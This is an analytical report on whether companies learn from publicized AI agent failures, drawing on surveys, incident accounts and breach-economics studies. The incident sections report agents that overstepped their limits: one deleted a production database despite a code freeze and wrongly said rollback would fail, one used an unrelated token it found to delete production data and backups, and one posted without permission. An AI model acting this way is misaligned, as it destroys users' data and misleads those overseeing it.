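| Fastest-growing investment | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Human review workflows | 31% | 30% |
| Monitoring of live systems | 30% | 26% |
| Automated evaluation | 19% | 21% |
| Safety and policy evaluation | 16% | 11% |

The numbers could be flat because companies kept the reviewers they already had, which doesn't require a bigger budget. They could also be flat because respondents gave more cautious survey answers but changed nothing at work. The survey question is a crude measure because it shows only which area will grow most, not how much a company spends on each.

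The surveys don't establish why respondents became more cautious. The July news is the obvious candidate, and by the end of August respondents could also have read about Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's training pause. VentureBeat had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen this news. Many companies also had problems of their own. In August, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment said an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests but then failed in front of customers within the past year. Plumb rules out the influence of a widely discussed essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development, because it was published on September 12, after the survey.

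Experiencing an agent failure doesn't seem to be enough to make a company cautious. In the July survey, organizations that had experienced one trusted automated tests less than others did but were moving faster to give agents autonomy, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The failures probably didn't cause the faster move to autonomy. More likely, companies that rely heavily on agents have both more failures and more ambitious plans for agents.

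It is also unclear whether the caution seen in August lasted. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that VentureBeat's October survey asked about replacing AI models, and there seem to be no newer figures on human approval.

### How many companies have safeguards at all

Many companies limited what their agents could do before the break-in. On July 2, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its research restricted agents to looking things up. A year earlier, a survey of 603 leaders covered by Fortune (2025) found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own.

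Readers can therefore easily mistake caution that predates an incident for a response to it. In September, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) opened with the Hugging Face incident and linked companies' limits on agents to fear that the agents would go rogue. But its main figures come from a report that Infosys and HfS Research published earlier in the year. In the report's survey of 500 companies, only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

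Reported adoption of particular safeguards varies widely depending on how demanding the survey question is. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 66% of organizations reported clear guardrails on what agents may do. In Deloitte's survey, only 21% had a "mature" governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on which decisions agents can make alone, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 30% had a robust and fully tested way to reverse an agent's actions.

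Two surveys came out after the break-in. In one, by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 32.7% of organizations gave agents least-privilege access (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In the other, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, more than half of respondents said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The Vanson Bourne survey included chatbots and prediction software as well as agents.

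| Survey | Date | Respondents | Sponsor or publisher | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | Fieldwork December 2025 to January 2026 | 804 senior managers at large companies, all running agents | Rubrik, which sells data recovery and agent controls | 30% have tested rollback |
| Deloitte | Published January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte, a consultancy | 21% have mature governance for agents |
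| Cloud Security Alliance | Published April 2026 | Organizations; the summary gives no sample size | Token Security, which sells identity security for software and agents | 66% have clear guardrails |
| EMA, in Mascellino | Published by September 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security, a security company | 32.7% use least privilege |
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | Published by November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | Unclear; the chief executive of Avanade, an IT firm, comments on the results | 87% need better ways to approve, monitor and control AI |

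These results can't show whether safeguards became more common after July. No two surveys used the same question, and the EMA respondents may have answered before the break-in, since their results came out on September 1. Several sponsors also sell a remedy for the gap they reported, so they have little reason to publicize reassuring figures. Rubrik, for example, sells a product that undoes agents' mistakes, though its 30% figure may still be accurate.

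Respondents may also believe they have safeguards that they lack. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, nearly three times the share that used least privilege. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, told Infosecurity Magazine that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced." In a survey by Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, 74% of organizations were confident that their tests would catch a failure serious enough to affect live systems, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release. Harness found no statistically significant link between confidence in security and whether an organization had had a security incident.

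Small differences in question wording can seem to reverse a survey's result. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reported in August that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents make production changes on their own with the right safeguards. In VentureBeat's survey the same month, 42% of respondents at organizations with agents expected to keep human approval. These answers are compatible because Caylent, a cloud services company, asked about acceptable conditions, and a manager can accept autonomy in principle while doubting that the necessary safeguards will exist soon.

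### Why reported incident rates run from half to 98%

About half of the organizations in VentureBeat's June and July surveys had an AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Galileo's *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* reports that 84.9% had "AI incidents" within six months. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 98% had experienced a "disruptive" incident involving an agent.

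Most of this spread probably comes from what each survey counted. VentureBeat's question leaves out an agent that deletes internal files without customers noticing, while Galileo's "AI incidents" need not involve an agent at all. Galileo also found a higher rate over six months than the Cloud Security Alliance did over a year, which would make no sense if they had counted the same events. Even within the EMA survey, the rate depends heavily on the definition. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organizations, but only 29% reported measurable impact. Another 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm.

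Respondents may mean different things by "agent". VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that most enterprises can't say whether their deployed systems are true multi-step agents.

The size of the companies matters as well, because these surveys count organizations with at least one incident. If each agent independently has the same chance q of an incident in a year, then for a company with n agents:

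chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 2%. A company with 10 agents then has an 18% chance of at least one incident, compared with 64% for a company with 50 agents and 98% for one with 200, even though their agents are equally safe. Every company in the Economist Enterprise survey had at least $500 million in annual revenue and was already running agents, so a high incident rate is unsurprising. A company that doubled its number of agents and halved the risk from each one would still report incidents about as often as before.

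Combining these surveys would not produce a meaningful trend. In date order, the rates would fall from 98% in the winter to about 50% in June and July, then rise to 65% by September. Even VentureBeat's own figures are hard to compare, because its 61% for August leaves out organizations that run no tests before deployment, whereas its 50% for June seems to include them.

### Why companies act, and why they hold back

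Fear of a similar failure seems to have led some companies to examine their own agents. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, quotes Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4, who says that boards now ask what an agent could reach and whether anyone is watching it in real time. Richard Ford of Integrity360, another security company, says customers have asked for AI agents to test their defenses after boards saw headlines about Hugging Face. Both work for companies that benefit from such interest. Their accounts are evidence that companies are asking questions and requesting tests, but not that any have changed an agent's permissions.

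An earlier failure had a similar effect on at least one practitioner, who wrote about it for INFORMS (2026), a professional association for operations research. After a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database, people at unrelated companies began citing the incident in internal reviews. "Replit" became shorthand for requirements that included sandboxes, least privilege and approval for destructive actions. A shared example can make it easier to argue for a general safeguard, though the account doesn't show how many companies adopted one.

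Competitive pressure discourages companies from tightening controls. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the study attributes to pressure to adopt agents. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorization for their company to stay competitive. Collard told Tredger that "nobody I speak to is cancelling agent programmes". Requiring human approval delays a company's work every day to prevent an incident that might never happen, and the delay becomes harder to justify if rivals drop the requirement.

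Competition discourages some safeguards more than others. In the Caylent survey, 83% of respondents said stronger guardrails would speed up their adoption of agents at least as much as more intelligent models would, according to RCPmag (2026). Audit logs and a tested way to undo mistakes can let a company give agents more work, so it has a commercial reason to pay for them. Human approval slows down each action it covers, so competition probably discourages it most. If the August shift in VentureBeat's survey was real, this makes it more interesting but also less likely to last.

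Some companies may also conclude that the developers' incidents have little to do with them. Alspach (2026) acknowledges in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that the incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced models' hacking abilities. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices, for example, has good reason to think the agent won't try to escape a sandbox.

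This argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's October disclosures involved agents looking for information online, which is ordinary office work, and similar behavior occurred when the company used agents internally. An agent can also cause harm without escaping from anything if a company has already given it access to a live database. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv told Alspach that the behavior was a "repeatable risk pattern" and not a one-off flaw.

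A company can't tell whether another organization's agent failure applies to it unless it knows which agents it runs and what they can access. In the EMA survey, 47% of organizations had no reliable inventory of their agents.

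## Do the same agent failures recur at other companies after they are publicized?

Surveys record what companies say about their agents, whereas recurrence depends on what the agents do. If a widely reported failure teaches other organizations, failures of that kind should become rarer per agent in use:

incident rate = incidents of one kind in a year ÷ agents in use that year

Suppose 10,000 agents have write access to live databases, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrecking one in a given year, so together they cause about 10 incidents a year. In response to a famous failure, half of the organizations remove that access, while the number of agents in use quadruples to 40,000. The 20,000 agents that still have access cause about 20 incidents a year. The rate per agent in use has halved, but because the number of incidents has doubled, people following the news would probably conclude that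 organizations had learned nothing.

The denominator has to include all agents in use. Dividing by only the agents that still have write access would give 0.1% in both years, because it would leave out the agents whose organizations learned from the failures and removed that access.

One good type of failure to track is an agent damaging live systems because it has broad credentials. The first famous case has a clear date, and the main remedy, least privilege, was standard computer security advice long before AI agents existed.

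### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

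SaaStr said the biggest cause was a design choice to have Replit apps use one database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent doing development work could reach the live records. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but these did not change what it could access.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones and restrict the agent to the development side by default. Replit also promised to migrate existing apps, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation launched in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

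This general safeguard protects live data from many kinds of mistake during development, and Replit's current documentation still describes a separate production database for each published app. According to that documentation, though, when a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made during development, including deleting tables and columns. A mistaken deletion can therefore still reach the live database if the user publishes without noticing it.

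The change covered one product. SaaStr warned at the time that no such platform could enforce a code freeze and that products including Cursor and Lovable still had basic security problems.

### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one of two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that this account came from four unnamed people. According to The Decoder's summary, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system.

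Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

The dispute is more about blame than about what happened. In both accounts, someone used an agent with too much access and a live service went down. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that was also true in the Replit case, and the remedy is the same whether a person or an agent runs the command.

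An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. It is unclear whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the action. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This is a general safeguard, but Amazon doesn't say how many teams the requirement covers.

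The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon first said it had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". The accounts of what happened differ too much for the incident to count as a case.

### DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, early 2026

Two deletions in 2026 destroyed backups along with live data. In February, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. The file was out of date, and the agent ran the command to destroy everything in it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that the command removed the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot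 they held internally.

Replit's remedy would have been hard to apply here, because moving live infrastructure requires access to it. Better safeguards would have been human approval for the destroy command and a backup that the agent's credentials could not delete. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists a published account by the founder, Alexey Grigorev, and its title mentions that he now pays 10% more for AWS. The extra money presumably buys better protection.

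PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses, lost its data to an AI agent in April. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor's, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups.

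The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them. But the agent sent its request through an older part of Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups.

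Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. This change has the widest reach of any described here because it protects all of Railway's customers, including those who never heard of PocketOS. Before this change, Railway had a useful safeguard that did not cover the place where an agent was acting, as was the case at OpenAI and Anthropic before July 2026.

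Railway did less about the token. It already offered narrower tokens, but its setup process made it easiest to create one with more access than the work required, and the company promised only to revisit this. Customers were still asking for narrower tokens after the delay was in place, in a Railway forum thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* An agent with an account-wide token might still find a database password and empty the tables, and a delay on deleting volumes would not undo that.

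PocketOS is the clearest case of recurrence. Two months earlier, DataTalks.Club had shown publicly that an agent able to delete a database may also be able to delete its backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* points out that in both cases, as at Replit, the data survived only in a layer the agent could not reach.

### Meta, March 2026

Meta confirmed that an internal agent was involved in a data exposure, but the case is a poor match for this class of failure. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an engineer asking a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an agent analyze the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorized staff for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.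 A spokesperson told Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, that no user data was mishandled.

An employee exposed the data using their own access, not the agent's credentials. Taking away the agent's permission to post might still have prevented this. The incident prompted a security review, but it is unclear what Meta changed afterwards.

### Repairs that stop at the company's own systems

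| Case | Missing safeguard | Had an earlier case here pointed to it? | What changed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation of the agent from live data | First case | Separate databases, better rollbacks, planning mode | One product |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Narrower permissions and review of production access | Yes, Replit | Mandatory peer review, plus unnamed safeguards | One company, extent unclear |
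| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Approval for destructive commands, backups out of the agent's reach | Partly, Replit | Unclear, but the founder pays more for AWS | At most one organization |
| Meta, March 2026 | Approval before the agent posts, a check before staff widen data access | No close match | Security review, outcome unclear | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Narrow tokens, backups out of the agent's reach | Yes, Replit and DataTalks.Club | 48-hour delay on deletions, but no narrower default for tokens | All of Railway's platform |

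Replit, Amazon and Railway all made broader changes than OpenAI's July 5 repair. But each company changed its own systems, and the next failure happened elsewhere. Replit's new databases could not have protected PocketOS, which used a different agent and host.

The cases therefore support a modified version of the local-repair view. Companies repaired their own products fairly broadly and, where the dates are known, within days. There is no sign in these cases that any company changed its product because of a failure at another, although Amazon had five months to learn from Replit's failure and Railway had nine.

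That evidence is seriously biased, because the table includes only organizations where something went wrong. A company that read about Replit and took away its agents' access to live data would not appear. INFORMS reports that people cited Replit in internal reviews, and some of them may have prevented a deletion that would otherwise be in the table. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same bias in their own collection, since organizations seldom report controls that work.

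### Why the number of reported incidents misleads

Researchers rarely see all incidents, so the count they work with has three parts:

reported incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share of incidents that become public

If reported incidents double while the number of agents quadruples, the conclusion depends entirely on the last term.

| Share of incidents that become public | Incidents per agent |
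|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halve |
| Doubles | Fall to a quarter |
| Falls to a quarter | Double |

The share could rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, while individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

The recurrence test will tend to understate learning, at least until reporters lose interest in these failures, because the publicity that is supposed to make a failure rarer also makes new cases more visible. After Replit, journalists recognized "AI agent deletes company database" as a story, and readers clicked on it. The next founder to lose a database had more reason to post about it and a better chance of being noticed.

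Public knowledge of these failures also depends on chance disclosures. Lemkin and Crane chose to post about their incidents. The Kiro outage became known as an AI incident because employees talked to a newspaper. Amazon had written an internal report on the cause but never published it.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how far counts and rates can diverge. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. They also searched two incident databases for matching entries.

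| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
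| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that total harm grew much more slowly than the sharp rise in the databases would imply, and that each conversation became safer. They are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The team's own model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use was not, and about a 10% probability that harm per use was rising. The team could make this calculation because OpenAI had published data on how often users raised the subject. No comparable figures exist for agents with access to live systems.

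### What the incident databases record

The growth of the AI Incident Database depends partly on press coverage. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that its incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and readers submit only some of that coverage, so the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the collection as representative of "public incidents". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that minor events are the most likely to be missing. If an agent deletes a table and someone restores it ten minutes later, that would count as a minor event.

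The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also depends on news but uses language models to sort it. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system gathers articles about an event for four days and will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. A story that develops over weeks can therefore count several times. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so a trend across that date may partly reflect the change.

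Some of the monitor's entries are not events. For example, it lists *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* as an AI incident, but the articles behind it mostly cover a survey by SailPoint, a security company, in which 80% of firms said their agents had taken unintended actions. That entry could represent hundreds of real incidents, but it identifies none of them. The monitor's AI-written summary of the Meta case is also incomplete, because it mentions the agent's bad advice but not the employee who acted on it.

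A database designed for agents avoids some of these problems. Kumar and colleagues merged duplicate reports and separated real harm from demonstrations by researchers. Their registry has 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026, and 92 of them are failures that no attacker triggered. But one security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, so the totals partly reflect how much one site publishes. The team could not establish what tool access the AI system had in any of the 487 records, which means that nobody can use the registry to count failures caused by broad credentials. They state plainly that it can't be used to estimate failure rates. (Their employer sells security products for agents, though that gives them little reason to understate what the data can show.)

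Far more agent failures occur than reach the news. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found 547 confirmed safety failures in problem reports that users posted publicly on GitHub. That is almost six times the registry's total for failures without an attacker, even though the paper covers only coding agents. Many of these failures were probably less serious than a lost database, but they suggest that the famous cases are a small sample.

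The known cases therefore show only that the failure still happens. Its rate may have fallen sharply since July 2025, or it may have risen.

The companies that host agents are best placed to supply the missing figures. Railway's 48-hour delay could be used to count near misses, because each deletion that a customer undoes is a mistake that would once have been permanent. Dividing that count by the number of deletions that agents request would give a rate that does not depend on press coverage. Railway would first have to identify which requests come from agents. Its system handled the PocketOS agent's request to delete the volume just as it would have handled one from an engineer or an automated script.

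## Do companies strengthen security after a breach, their own or a rival's?

The publicized cases of AI agents deleting company databases go back less than eighteen months, which is too short a time to tell whether organizations have changed their habits for good. Data breaches have a much longer record. US state laws require companies to notify the people affected, and listed companies also publish accounts and annual reports. Researchers have matched these documents to the dates of breaches, which gives them comparison groups and several years of follow-up that nobody yet has for agent failures.

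### What breached companies change

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, studied 307 successful attacks on 224 US-listed firms between 2005 and 2017. They used difference-in-differences to compare attacked firms with matched firms that had looked about equally likely to be attacked. After the attacks, the share of firms whose board explicitly oversaw firm-wide risk rose by 19 percentage points more among attacked firms than among the matched firms. Most of the rise came from boards that gave the job to a committee.

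Kamiya and colleagues argue that a company with an accurate view of its risk, and enough cash to cover the damage, would have no reason to change its policies after an attack. If the board does change something, it had probably underestimated the risk, although it could also be overreacting to bad luck.

A risk committee can press managers to adopt safeguards, but a list of a board's committees doesn't show whether anyone then restricted an account or encrypted a database.

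Investors put less pressure on breached companies than one might expect. To measure their reaction, researchers use an event study, which compares a share's movement around the announcement with what the wider market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

The attacks that Kamiya and colleagues studied had an average abnormal return of −0.84% over three days, or about $495 million for the average attacked company, which was worth $59 billion. The fall was significant only when the attackers took financial information, such as bank details or social security numbers. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (2021) examined 58 first-time breaches at large companies and found a drop the day after the announcement but no detectable effect on market value one, three or five years later, so pressure from shareholders may not last.

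Boards mostly don't seem to see a breach as a management failure, judging by their treatment of chief executives, which is a rough sign. Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies were no more likely than others to change their chief executive, and that total pay stayed about the same. In a fairly small sample, boards did cut bonuses by 5 percentage points as a share of pay and replace some stock options, which reward risk-taking, with restricted stock, which tends to make executives more cautious.

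An earlier version of Tosun's work, Bianchi and Tosun's *Cyber-Attacks and Stock Market Activity*, attracted attention for reporting that chief executives' pay tended to rise after a breach compared with pay at other firms. Warwick Business School's *Bosses more likely than rivals to receive pay rise after cyber attack* described this as an investment in management to address structural flaws. In the later paper, however, pay at breached companies stayed at around $11.5 million, while pay at the comparison companies fell from $10 million to $8 million. Breached companies may simply have left pay alone when others were cutting it.

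A second breach might cost executives more. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Repeated data breaches and executive compensation* that chief executives' total pay fell after repeated breaches.

The findings on research and development (R&D) also vary. Tosun found that breached companies spent less on R&D relative to their assets for up to five years. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 928 breach disclosures at 355 US firms and found that R&D spending fell relative to sales, with larger falls at high-tech firms and those that spend heavily on marketing. But *How do repeated data breaches affect firm policies?* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies spent more on both R&D and advertising after repeated breaches.

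None of this shows whether security improved. A company that cuts research may be moving the money to security, as Rana and colleagues suggest, or it may be short of cash. Some of the money clearly goes elsewhere. Kamiya and colleagues cite two studies in which breached companies invested more in corporate social responsibility in the following years, which may help repair their reputations but doesn't protect their systems.

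### Expensive breaches lead to more spending

The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks a random sample of businesses and charities by telephone about their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year, and what they have since done to prevent others like it. One possible answer is that they increased their spending on cybersecurity.

In 496 responses from 2018 to 2020, organizations were more likely to give that answer if the breach had cost them more. The survey sorts costs into 12 bands, from under £100 to £5 million or more. Each step up multiplied the odds of extra spending by about 1.27:

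odds of extra spending = chance of extra spending ÷ chance of no extra spending

Suppose 10% of companies spend more after a breach that cost between £1,000 and £5,000. The same relationship predicts that about 22% would do so after a breach four bands higher, costing between £50,000 and £100,000. Most companies would then spend no more than before, even after a fairly expensive breach.

Who discovers the breach may also matter. When an outsider such as a customer, a bank or the police reported it, each step up in cost raised the odds of extra spending by about 69%. When the company found the breach itself, the figure was about 12%. This is plausible because an outside report is evidence that the company's own monitoring failed, which gives security staff a better case for more money. But the difference between the two groups is only about 1.7 standard errors, which passes the usual 5% threshold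 in a test for a difference in one direction but not in the more common test for a difference in either direction.

The survey also covers different organizations each year, so it can't show whether the extra spending lasted. Because the question is about preventing breaches "like this", some of the spending must have gone to narrow fixes for that kind of breach.

### Is spending a fair stand-in for security?

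Money is easier to count than safeguards, but it can mislead in both directions.

A company can spend a lot on security without benefiting much. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied US hospitals, which are legally required to spend a minimum amount on IT security. Some adopted security practices symbolically and others substantively, and this affected how much they benefited from their investment. For example, a hospital might buy an intrusion detection system because inspectors expect one, but assign nobody to read its alerts. Its accounts would look the same as those of a hospital that investigates every alert.

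A company can also become safer without spending more on security. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed firms for eight years, and the version published in *MIS Quarterly* expanded the panel to 311. It examined both whether breaches prompt investment and whether investment prevents breaches. Awareness of threats led firms to invest more in general IT than in security. General IT also protected firms more comprehensively than security investment alone, provided they knew enough about countermeasures to implement it well.

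That result makes sense because many breaches start with a weakness in an old or badly organized system, and adding a security product may not fix it. Replacing the system can remove the weakness, but accountants would record the cost as ordinary IT spending. Similarly, separating development databases from live ones was probably the most useful thing Replit did after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, but a researcher who looked only at Replit's security budget might have missed it.

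Some good safeguards cost almost nothing. An administrator can remove an agent's write access in a few minutes, and the main drawback is the inconvenience to the people who relied on it. Studies of spending will miss such changes almost completely, so they are better at detecting whether a breach got management's attention than whether the company became harder to breach.

### Hospitals that invested before and after a failure

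Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, come closer to measuring security itself, because they looked at whether investment was followed by fewer failures. They studied 2,386 US healthcare organizations. The data covered 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They called investments made before a security failure proactive and those made afterwards reactive.

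Their model estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which organizations suffer a failure at a given time. Each extra unit of investment multiplies the hazard by a constant:

new hazard = old hazard × e^β

Kwon and Johnson valued security controls at estimated market prices and found a β of −0.041 for proactive investment, meaning each extra unit was associated with a hazard about 4% lower (e^−0.041 ≈ 0.96). For reactive investment, β was 0.002, indistinguishable from no effect. They found consistent results when they counted the controls instead of pricing them.

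Proactive investment had less benefit under outside pressure. For organizations subject to a relevant law, its coefficient shrinks to −0.041 + 0.032 = −0.009, so each extra unit was associated with only about a 1% lower hazard of failure. Perhaps organizations under a mandate buy whatever satisfies the rule, rather than choosing what they need as voluntary investors do. The law itself was still associated with fewer failures, so the smaller benefit is not evidence that mandates do harm.

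Johnson concludes in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that healthcare organizations should "stop chasing the past". A bit more caution is warranted, because the proactive effect being statistically significant while the reactive one isn't does not establish that the two differ. If the estimates are roughly independent, the gap between them is about 1.7 standard errors, again just short of the usual threshold for significance.

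Reactive investment could also look less effective than it is because it can improve detection. The controls in the study included intrusion detection, and a hospital that installs it after a breach may start to notice failures it would previously have missed. Organizations that invest before anything goes wrong may also be better run in other ways. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this self-selection, but such corrections rarely remove the problem entirely.

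Kwon and Johnson classify investments by their timing, not by whether they are local fixes or general safeguards. OpenAI's narrow repair of July 5 and its much broader monitoring rules of August were both reactive. If reactive investment in hospitals achieved little, one plausible reason is that much of it was as narrow as the July 5 repair. But Kwon and Johnson's estimates can't separate narrow reactive investments from broad ones, so they don't show that safeguards fail merely because they come late.

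### Companies that only heard about a breach

*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) examines whether companies change after a peer suffers a data breach. Its main measure is the number of material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's internal controls serious enough to let a significant error into its published accounts.

Ashraf found that after a peer's breach, non-breached companies had fewer material weaknesses, both overall and in IT alone. They also became more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management. Ashraf controlled for unobserved features of each company that changed over time, which makes it less likely that the companies were improving anyway. The association varied with the type of breach, the company and its board, so the average includes companies that responded strongly and others that may have done nothing.

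This is some of the best evidence that organizations learn from others' failures. It is stronger than the VentureBeat surveys or the anonymous accounts from banks because it concerns flaws in controls rather than what people say they plan to do.

Ashraf found a drop in reported weaknesses, which suggests that companies had repaired some of their controls. The drop could also mean that people had stopped looking for weaknesses, but evidence about auditors makes this less likely. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) found that after a breach at one client, auditors became more likely to report material weaknesses at their other clients. Many of the companies they flagged later suffered a breach, and fewer breaches followed when they gave a client a clean opinion. If breaches make auditors stricter, that alone should increase the number of reported weaknesses.

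Auditors also help spread lessons from one company's breach to other companies. Managers may read about a breach elsewhere and decide that their own company is different. An auditor who has watched one client deal with a breach knows what to look for at the next client, and managers can't easily ignore a formal finding. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) found that improvements in auditing reduced the likelihood of a data breach. The improvements seem to have come from outside the companies, so the result is less likely to reflect well-run companies having better auditors.

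As Liu explains, though, auditors only have to test the controls over systems that matter for financial reporting. Their testing can also benefit other systems because companies' data and controls are increasingly connected, but auditors don't have to examine everything that an attacker might want.

Broader spending figures are much weaker evidence that companies learn from each other's breaches. Gartner, a research firm, estimates that worldwide spending on information security grew by 7.9% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2015, after attackers stole the card details of millions of Target's customers in 2013. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* (Jeong, Lee and Lim, 2019) mentions these figures alongside anecdotes about competitors that felt pushed to act. But spending might have been growing at about the same rate before the breach.

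### Do rivals gain from a breach?

Companies have less reason to learn from a rival's breach if they profit from it. For example, customers who no longer trust Target can shop at Walmart. Economists call this a competition effect. A breach can also make investors wonder which company in the industry is next, which economists call contagion. Both can happen at once, so rivals' share prices show only which effect is stronger.

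Jeong, Lee and Lim studied 118 breaches and found that competitors gained market value on average. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample and found that competitors lost value on average. *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks* (Wu, 2025) found that other firms in the industry often gained after malicious breaches.

| Study | Breaches | Effect on other companies in the industry |
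|---|---|---|
| Jeong, Lee and Lim | 118, from 2010 to 2017 | Competitors gained |
| Haislip and colleagues | 353, from January 2010 to March 2018 | Industry peers lost 0.13% over three days |
| Wu | Breaches from 2005 to 2018 | Other firms often gained after malicious breaches |

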